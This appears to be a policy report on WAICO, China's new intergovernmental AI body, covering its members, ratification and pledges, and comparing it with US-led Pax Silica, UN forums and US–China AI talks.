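Being a founder carries less influence at WAICO than it did at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose founders helped write its charter, because the states that joined WAICO at the end of July signed a finished text. They may still influence how the organization works in practice. Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Russia's foreign ministry promised to keep helping to improve WAICO's working mechanisms so that they reflect the interests of all members. This suggests that the members had not settled everything when they signed.

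### What the members agreed

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Russian accounts are more specific. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* gives three aims:

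- expanding international cooperation on AI under the principles of the UN Charter
- making AI technology and services more widely available
- promoting AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy.

The organization's functions include harmonizing technical standards, making AI products from different countries work together, and encouraging open-source development, according to the Russian government's press service (Смирнова, 2026, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*). Members are also supposed to exchange experience, coordinate their national AI strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

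Nearly all of this concerns the use and spread of AI. Work on common standards could eventually include standards for testing dangerous models, but neither the Chinese summary nor these Russian accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or accept limits on development. They list safety as an aim but name no task that would serve it. The institutes' network did not require its members to test anything either, but its members were set up to do that work.

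The same accounts leave out most of what would show who controls WAICO: its governing organs, voting rules, funding sources, and withdrawal terms. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, which may well specify some of these. The Chinese government, which wants more states to join, has not emphasized them.

The voting rule matters most to China. If every member has one vote, smaller states can outvote China, as they can any large country in the UN General Assembly. If votes depend on contributions, as they largely do at the infrastructure bank, China could probably block decisions alone, since it has by far the largest economy among the members. A consensus rule would protect every member but make it hard to agree on anything demanding.

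Funding raises a similar problem. China can easily afford a secretariat in Shanghai, and many of the other members are poor. But an organization that depends on one government for its budget will struggle to criticize that government's companies, regardless of its charter. A modest fee from every member would make WAICO more independent and show how much the others value it.

### Ratification and the November 26 date

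A treaty of this kind usually binds a state only after the state's own institutions approve it. China became the first signatory to ratify the agreement on November 6, 2026, when the standing committee of its legislature approved it in a one-sentence decision (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, presented the quick ratification, less than four months after signing, as proof of China's commitment. It argued that technology is moving quickly while governance remains fragmented and gives developing countries too little representation.

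Russia followed on about November 18, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree requires the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the treaty's depositary, which means it keeps the original and records which states have accepted it.

Klerk.ru gives November 26, 2026 as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect. The date probably belongs to the decree, since Russian decrees commonly take effect a week after publication, which fits a decree published on November 18. A treaty that creates an organization usually needs a set number of acceptances before it enters into force, and few of the 38 signatories are likely to have finished their approvals within three weeks of China's approval. If the agreement requires only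 a few acceptances, the date could be right for both.

Even if WAICO legally existed, it would still have to start operating. On November 9, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as still being set up. He said China would push for it to begin operating and would focus on cooperation and training for developing countries, as 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported.

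### The members

The table covers the 37 signatories named in two Russian reports. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists the first 29, and 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) adds the eight that signed at the end of July. The regional grouping is this report's own.

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 or 31 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
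| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |

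Reuters also counted ten African countries at the signing ceremony, so the figure of thirteen after July is fairly secure.

The 38 signatories are a respectable start for a new organization, but they make up about a fifth of the UN's members and fall well short of the whole developing world. Thirteen are African states, about a quarter of the African Union's 55 members, and Nigeria and Egypt are not among them. India, which has the strongest claim after China to speak for other developing countries on AI, did not sign either. Thailand did not sign, though its prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference the next day.

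China is also the only country in the table whose companies build models close to the frontier. Kenya, the only country in the table that was also a founding member of the institutes' network, could in principle carry testing methods from one body to the other.

The members have different reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Dmitry Grigorenko, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for AI, expected membership to help sell Russian technology abroad. Such self-interest can support cooperation, but a government's joining to find customers does not mean it has agreed to follow China on difficult issues.

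### What China promised

Xi's speech in Shanghai contained several practical pledges, as 李 (2026), in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, reported:

- China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years.
- It will set up centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
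- It will help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. Divided equally, that is about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 members, or fewer than eight for each of the world's more than 130 developing countries. Even a few places could help a small ministry with nobody trained to assess an AI system, but the pledge will not by itself close the gap between rich and poor countries. The value of a place is also unclear, because a two-day seminar and a year of technical study could each count as one.

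China made these promises in its own name, so a country does not have to join WAICO to benefit from a center that China runs with the African Union, or to apply for training open to developing countries in general. Nor does it have to join to use China's open-weight models, which people have downloaded more than ten billion times, according to Chinese state media. For membership to be worth much, WAICO has to offer more than the access to Chinese AI that nonmembers can also get. Under the export controls that Beijing proposed in October, WAICO could do this by giving members easier access to the most advanced models.

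Xi also asked other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials often use against American technology restrictions. WAICO gives Beijing a place to gather support for that position. Three months later, Beijing made the position harder to defend by proposing its own controls on security grounds.

### How a coding study places WAICO

The most systematic study of WAICO appeared in June 2026, a month before the signing. William Guey of Tsinghua University in Beijing and four colleagues, three of them also at Tsinghua, compared WAICO's proposed design with the designs of fourteen other AI instruments and institutions. They used public founding documents and published their data.

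Guey and colleagues rated how strongly each document emphasizes various principles, with 0 for no emphasis, 0.5 for some and 1 for strong emphasis. They then combined five of the ratings into an orientation index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. Each body also has a separate rating for how open its membership is, from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal), and a formalization score out of 5.

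| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
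| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

WAICO could score +2.0 and the institutes' network −1.0 even if both gave safety the highest possible rating. A body that strongly emphasizes sovereignty, development, openness and safety but leaves out rights scores 3 − 1, or +2, while one that emphasizes only safety scores 0 − 1, or −1. The three-point difference comes entirely from the other principles. Since the Action Plan's principles include safety, WAICO's score is better evidence that it puts little weight on human rights than that it neglects safety.

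The study's main claim is that WAICO fills a gap, because no existing multilateral body combines universal membership, no test of political values and an agenda centered on development. This claim depends partly on how the study classifies existing bodies. It treats UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all states and scores +1.0, as close to the center, but places the institutes' network, which scores −1.0, firmly on the rights-and-safety side. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works to close the digital divide, is also open to all states. Guey and colleagues answer that the union is a technical agency that does not put sovereignty first, and that they claim only that the exact combination is new. That answer is fair but narrows the finding. WAICO is new mainly because it separates development from the human rights commitments that accompany it at the UN.

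None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in the study makes development its central concern, and six score zero on it, while six of the seven others receive the highest rating for it. Most of these instruments date from before January 2025, when the United States was still active in safety diplomacy. WAICO's development agenda therefore addresses a need that American leadership had not met even before its retreat. The coordination that the United States abandoned was about safety, and WAICO's known functions hardly overlap with it.

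The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its coding. Nobody has tested whether independent coders would assign the same scores, and WAICO's scores are based on statements of intent, which tend to be broader than negotiated law. The formalization score is also out of date. WAICO now has a list of signatories and a published agreement, which should be worth at least 2 points. If the agreement includes voting rules and a budget, the score could rise to 4. A functioning secretariat would then raise it to the maximum of 5.

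### Predictions and members

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO's membership, and all have held up so far.

They expected it to consist mainly of developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. None of the 37 states in the table belongs to the European Union or the G7. Most are developing countries, though Russia, Belarus and a few wealthy states such as Brunei are not.

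They also expected no political test for members. The signatories include democracies such as Brazil, one-party states and monarchies, and Beijing is still inviting more countries. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights, but every UN member has already accepted those.

Finally, they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 whose members commit to human rights and democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which had all joined the partnership by 2024, have also signed the WAICO agreement. No other state in the table had joined the partnership by then, so the overlap is three out of 37, or about 8 percent.

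These successes are weaker evidence of WAICO's purpose than they might seem. Reports of the invitees' regional spread were already circulating when the paper appeared, so the predictions were not especially risky. They would also have come true whether WAICO were a serious rival to Western institutions, a discussion club or a public relations exercise, because each would attract roughly the same governments. The three states in both groups show that governments need not choose between them. Kazakhstan has gone further and joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

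### Rival, partner, caucus or display

Guey and colleagues consider three roles that WAICO might play. One is as a competitor to the Western clubs, which would attract governments that felt like guests in institutions designed by others. Based on the functions that Russian officials describe, such competition is most plausible in technical standards. If 38 countries adopted a common Chinese-backed standard for AI products, exporters elsewhere would have to take it into account. But to compete with the institutes' network, WAICO would need to run joint tests of advanced models, and nobody has announced plans for that.

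WAICO might instead complement the UN. Chinese statements describe the UN as the main place for global rules, and Russia's foreign ministry says WAICO should support negotiations there. Guterres's presence in Shanghai made this idea somewhat more credible. But although Beijing spoke in 2023 of creating an institution through UN talks, it later chose to create a separate organization, for which it hosts the headquarters and holds the founding documents. The two bodies could also compete for the attention of small foreign ministries, which have few diplomats to send to either.

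Guey and colleagues find that the organization best fits a third role, as a group in which developing countries agree on common positions before taking them to larger forums. They call this "a caucus with an address". Developments since the signing support this view, because Guo's emphasis on training and Russia's emphasis on UN negotiations both fit a caucus better than a regulator. Seven of the ten members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, appear in the table, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates do not. India's absence is the caucus's weak point, because without India it cannot easily claim to speak for the developing world.

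WAICO may instead be mainly for display. Colville's history of Chinese AI policy shows that Beijing has long wanted AI to raise its international status, and a signing ceremony with the UN secretary-general serves that purpose even if the organization does nothing afterward. WAICO's aims are worded generally, it went a year without public members, and China's pledges do not depend on it, all of which fits this view. Guey and colleagues themselves noted before the signing that it was undefined who would pay and who would decide.

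However, if China had wanted only a display, it could have issued another declaration. Instead it chose a treaty, took it through its legislature in under four months and persuaded dozens of governments to sign. These steps are a smaller commitment than a large budget would be, but they create an organization that later governments can use for purposes its founders did not plan. Keohane's argument that institutions are easier to maintain than to create applies here too. If a serious AI accident made governments want common rules quickly, WAICO's members would already have a legal framework and a place to meet.

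For now, any safety duty that WAICO adopted would fall mostly on Chinese developers, because hardly any other companies in the member states build frontier models. This would help the other members, many of which rely on Chinese AI. They could ask Beijing for test results on the models their hospitals and ministries use, or for a warning when a developer finds a dangerous flaw. China would have to share information about its companies with 37 other governments, which is a greater commitment than any it made in founding the organization.

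## How other governments and the United Nations responded

By November 2026, 38 states had signed the agreement that created WAICO, and about two dozen governments had joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Only Kazakhstan had joined both. Either country can lead only if other governments follow, and these choices indicate what those governments want from Washington and Beijing. Most wanted investment, chips, training or cheap models. Hardly any had to choose between an American and a Chinese approach to severe risks, because neither grouping offered much of one.

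### Pax Silica and the Opportunity statement

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that deals with the AI supply chain, from mines and power plants to chip factories, data centers and AI models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology think tank. The declaration is not binding.

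Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues put the total after the summit at 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other governments signed a looser text, which the press calls the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full wording as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation, joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and more private investment across borders, and they say they will explore exporting AI technology together. The text calls for "secure and trusted" AI but does not contain the word "safety" or mention tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports or limits. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's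 AI footprint* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments should look at AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through that of restriction. Signing commits a government to almost nothing, so the other 34 signatures are better evidence of goodwill toward Washington than of willingness to follow it.

The practical benefits of Pax Silica are still small. One project, Pax Pass, would speed up shipments of AI-related goods through Panama for approved partners. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists the common complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*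 describes it as mainly a signal to the rest of the world, since it contains no new policy on semiconductors. Membership can also provoke opposition at home. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

A smaller group went further in November, when the United States and nine partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed a declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed the text in full. The signatories agreed on the need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure in the AI supply chain, and proposed five working groups. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence"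 for some participants, so not all of them have adopted Trump's new term.

One of the five groups would work on the security and resilience of AI. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to Emirati state news agency WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The security group's work is the part of Pax Silica closest to safety coordination. Preventing the theft of a powerful model reduces one serious danger, but the ten governments announced no joint tests of what such a model might do under its owner's control. In Beijing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) dismissed the signatories as an exclusive small circle.

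### The draft letter

Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department was preparing in August to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from the US coalition if they also joined China's. Officials had drafted a letter to the signatories of the Opportunity statement, in which they wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Outlook India quotes another passage of the letter, which rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

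The draft was undated and unsent when Reuters reported it, and it did not name China or WAICO. But an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The Chinese embassy replied that such actions would stifle progress on AI. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

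Soon after the Reuters report, The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* still described the letter as unsent. Nothing public suggests that Washington has sent it since. In October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups.

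The leak may have discouraged some governments. WAICO had 38 signatories when The Next Web wrote about it and still had 38 on November 9. But the most eager governments had signed in July, and others may be waiting to learn what WAICO costs and how it votes.

A threat to exclude a country works only if the country would lose something valuable. In the shared testing system example, members could withhold test results that outsiders wanted. So far, Pax Silica can withhold a place in a shipping pilot, a share of modest grants and the prospect of investment. Washington could make the threat much stronger by linking membership to advanced chips or frontier models. But it would then be asking partners to depend even more on technology that it cut off in June.

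### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. This fits its long-standing policy of keeping good relations with competing powers, which its diplomats call "multi-vector". In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

Kazakhstan has more to bargain with than most countries that buy AI from abroad. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American nuclear power companies received, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also produces copper, titanium and other metals that electronics and power grids need, and one of its mining companies plans to produce gallium, which is used in some chips. American officials want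 these supplies partly because China has used its dominance in minerals to put pressure on other countries in trade disputes. If they expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, they would weaken one of the projects they were trying to protect.

In return, the Kazakh government hopes for investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev said the country wanted to process its minerals at home and build data centers instead of just exporting raw materials. China offers Kazakhstan research partnerships. On August 18, four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI system for scientific research.

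That agreement must have been in preparation before the leak, so it was probably not a reply to Washington. Officials in neighboring Uzbekistan, which has joined WAICO and wants closer ties with the United States on AI, were more direct. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said American companies offered the most advanced chips and models while China offered much cheaper open-source ones, and "we would like to have access to both" (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026).

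### India

India chose one side but continued to take part in the other forums. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and joined Pax Silica as the summit closed. It was also a partner country at the G7 summit in June and signed the San Francisco declaration in November.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Pax Silica with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to restrict chip exports that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. Pax Silica aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, so far without licenses. This change is attractive to countries that want to build their own AI industries but lack advanced chips.

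India's absence from WAICO is harder to explain by economics, since India could also have taken Chinese training and models. India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it does not refuse to join Chinese-led institutions on principle. Its rivalry with Beijing is a likely reason, and so is Pakistan's being a founder of WAICO. India also wants to speak for developing countries on AI, which would be harder as an ordinary member of a body in Shanghai.

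Even so, some Indians share the grievance that WAICO appeals to. A commentary in The Indian Express warns that legitimate safety concerns could become a pretext for denying technology to poorer countries, as it says happened with environmental and labor standards in trade. It cites the American order in June that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. It also expects WAICO to have immense appeal in the developing world. India's choice therefore reflects its relations with China more than its confidence in the United States.

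### Brazil

Brazil is a founding member of WAICO and has not joined Pax Silica, but it keeps its ties with Western governments. It belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, and France invited it to the G7 summit as a partner a month before the signing in Shanghai. Kenya, another WAICO founder, was also a G7 partner in June.

Brazil's motives must partly be inferred. It has no company near the AI frontier, so it has to get its most capable models from abroad. WAICO has so far asked little of its members, and it offers Brazil an early say in technical standards that Brazilian companies may later have to meet. The known terms don't require Brazil to turn down American technology.

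Brazil's commitment is also provisional, because its Congress must approve treaties. In October, RUSI expected that a right-leaning Congress and pressure from China, the United States and Europe would constrain Brazilian foreign policy whoever won the presidential election. Brazil's signature shows that its government wanted a seat in July 2026, but ratification would be stronger evidence that the country wants to keep it.

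### The European Union

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on June 25. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure supplies of chips and new opportunities for European business as the reasons. It also says the partnership will help the EU achieve "tech sovereignty", by which Europeans mostly mean control over their own digital infrastructure. The EU makes few advanced chips and has to get them from somewhere, so joining an American supply-chain group need not contradict its aim of depending less on others.

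Accounts conflict on whether China has invited the EU to join WAICO. In October the Brussels news service Rapporteur reported that Beijing had offered the Commission a place and that the Commission had told national experts about it. The Cypriot outlet Philenews, relaying the report, noted that Washington would regard any alignment with China on AI as hostile. On October 23 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied that the EU had received any official invitation, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Both accounts could be true if Chinese diplomats raised the idea informally.

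Regnier said the risks of AI were global and that the EU already worked on them with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He also mentioned Pax Silica as a forum where the EU raises its concerns. Europeans use Chinese models too, so the EU has a reason to keep talking to Beijing about safety, but it can do so without joining WAICO.

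### What governments gain by keeping options open

| Government | Pax Silica | WAICO | Other ties | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Founder | Research agreements with China | Investment from one side, technology from both |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Outside | G7 partner, host of the 2026 summit | Access to American chips, freedom to lead its own initiatives |
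| Brazil | Outside | Founder | G7 partner, Global Partnership on AI | A say in standards at little cost |
| European Union | Joined June 2026 | Outside, reported offer in dispute | UN, G7, G20, OECD | Chip supplies, with its own rules intact |

The June suspension of Anthropic's models, which applied to "any foreign national" inside or outside the United States, gave all these governments a reason to hedge. Helberg defended a careful approach to releasing advanced models, saying it protected friendly countries from attack. But Tanner and colleagues report from a July discussion among officials and experts that many signatories of Pax Silica have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

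Chinese open-weight models offer insurance against later decisions by the Chinese or US government, because a company or ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it. The Next Web reported that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million in 2026 for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can account for many of them, but the gap is large. Participants in the July discussion said some firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American ones were less accessible or affordable.

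The popularity of Chinese models such as Qwen does not translate directly into support for China's diplomacy, because nobody needs to join WAICO to download them. A government may rely on Chinese models but distrust Beijing's intentions and sign an American declaration. Keeping options open also harms safety, because a government that wants to stay on good terms with two suppliers has little reason to press either of them for test results or incident reports.

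### China's invitation to the United States

In November 2026, shortly before Trump went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng wrote in the *People's Daily* that China welcomed other countries, including the United States, to join WAICO. He added that China and the United States could compete and cooperate at the same time. UA.News reported this in *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

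The offer carried little risk for China, since the Trump administration objects to standing international bodies with authority over AI. It also let China present itself as the side that excludes nobody, in contrast to the American draft letter. If the United States did accept, WAICO would change more than if another thirty developing countries joined. It would include the governments of the two countries that build most frontier AI, and China would have to share control of an organization it had designed without American advice.

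### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as member states had promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and human oversight.

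The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to make rules or inspect models. Its current mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in the July discussion thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and doubted that it would produce results, particularly because the UN was about to change its secretary-general.

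The Scientific Panel has a three-year mandate and a clearer job. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In its first report, the panel covered subjects from labor markets to security and warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence is clear. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

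The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. This makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's findings, but it leaves the hardest step, deciding how to respond to them, to a Dialogue that cannot make decisions. In Young's terms, the panel can provide intellectual leadership, but the UN has little structural leadership to support it.

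#### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva meeting, organizers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments that favored training may still be concerned about AI's dangers. Most have no frontier developer to restrain and too few engineers to test foreign models, so training is what they can use now. They may also have tailored their answers to the UN, which has long experience in development work but none in testing frontier models. Some capacity-building is also a step toward safety coordination, because a ministry that cannot assess an AI system cannot take much part in it.

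The ranking still affects the argument that China can lead because other governments want someone to coordinate safety. Demand is strongest for training and access, which China offers both through WAICO and on its own. A country can win many followers by meeting that demand without doing any of the work on severe risks that the United States dropped. The governments that want binding safeguards on frontier models are mostly European, and no EU state has joined WAICO, so the strongest supporters of safety rules are largely not the governments likely to follow China.

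Other UN activity also emphasizes access. In July the International Telecommunication Union helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and the chiefs of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. At the union's summit that month, the Chinese think tank CAICT invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. That proposal is closer to safety coordination than most of what China has announced for WAICO, though it does not require Chinese developers to submit their models.

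### Other candidates for leadership

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest candidate to supply technical safety work, given its budget, its testing experience and Britain's role as coordinator of the institutes' network. But the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, and the institute depends on those companies for early access. China is also outside the network. Britain brought the United States and China to the Bletchley summit in 2023, but it has since joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration, which may make China less willing to share sensitive test results with it.

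Unlike Britain's institute, the EU can require information from developers that sell in its market. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. European standards bodies have also begun to approve the technical standards that support the act. The act applies to American and Chinese companies without the consent of either government. But a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe, and the EU has been delaying some of its other AI rules to help its own industry. The EU would also face more obstruction than Britain, because Washington treats foreign regulation of American companies as a burden to fight.

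Singapore has neither a frontier developer nor a large market, but it is a founding member of both Pax Silica and the institutes' network and has good relations with Beijing. It could host talks, suggest compromises and contribute testers, as Young's entrepreneurial leaders do, but it could not pay for a global system or make a reluctant company take part in one.

The table applies the six conditions for a successor to these candidates and to the UN. The ratings are this reference's own.

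| Condition | Britain and the institutes' network | European Union | Singapore | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Strong in testing | Strong market, few frontier models | Limited | Limited |
| Willingness to pay | Strong | Partial: delays to its own rules | Partial | Depends on members |
| Followers | Partial: China is outside | Partial: companies in its market must comply | Partial: welcome as a host | Strong on attendance |
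| Institution able to decide | Weak: no duties on members | Strong within the EU | Weak | Weak |
| Credibility on safety | Strong | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Fairly strong through the panel |
| No effective US obstruction | Partial: needs American developers' consent | Not met | Mostly met | Not met |

No candidate meets all six conditions, but the four could divide the work. Britain could test models, the EU could require disclosure, the UN panel could assess the evidence, and Singapore could host talks between governments about it. Keohane and Snidal's arguments allow for such shared leadership. American and Chinese developers would still have to cooperate, which none of the four can guarantee.

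### Several bodies, two blocs or nobody

Many bodies now convene governments on AI, so there is no vacuum. In about six weeks of summer 2026, leaders and officials met at the G7 in France, the UN in Geneva, Pax Silica in Washington and the AI conference in Shanghai. A small foreign ministry might well find that there are too many meetings.

Pax Silica and WAICO are competing over technology and supply chains, but most UN members belong to neither. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by the autumn, including the EU. Together the two groups include about 82 of the UN's 193 members, counting every EU member as covered by the EU's signature and counting Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, only once. That leaves about 111 outside both groups. However, the two groups contain most of the companies and factories that matter for frontier AI, so the rivalry is more serious than the number of members suggests.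 It would harden if Washington sent its letter or if Beijing began to reserve its best models for WAICO members.

A gap remains in safety coordination. The institutes' network still shares testing methods, but China does not take part. The UN brings the United States and China together for talks but cannot test models or set limits, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has announced a system for warning other countries about dangerous AI incidents. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes harm.

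## Official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI directly since 2023. Only two rounds of official talks, known as Track 1, are confirmed, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, though the presidents also raised the subject at summits. By November 2026 the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel for notifying each other of dangerous AI events, but they had not publicly explained how the channel would work.

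### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met six months later, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to a Chinese state radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, the delegations discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support the technology's development. The Chinese side offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. American officials said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides announced no agreement and did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

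In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Both gave up little by making this promise, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither can check whether the other keeps it. But the promise was precise, because it covered a single decision.

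There were no known official talks on AI in 2025. When Trump met Xi in South Korea that October, the main result was a truce in their trade war. TAG24's May 2026 report *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* found that little further cooperation had followed the nuclear statement.

### The Beijing summit and the trade negotiators

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Both governments were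 worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

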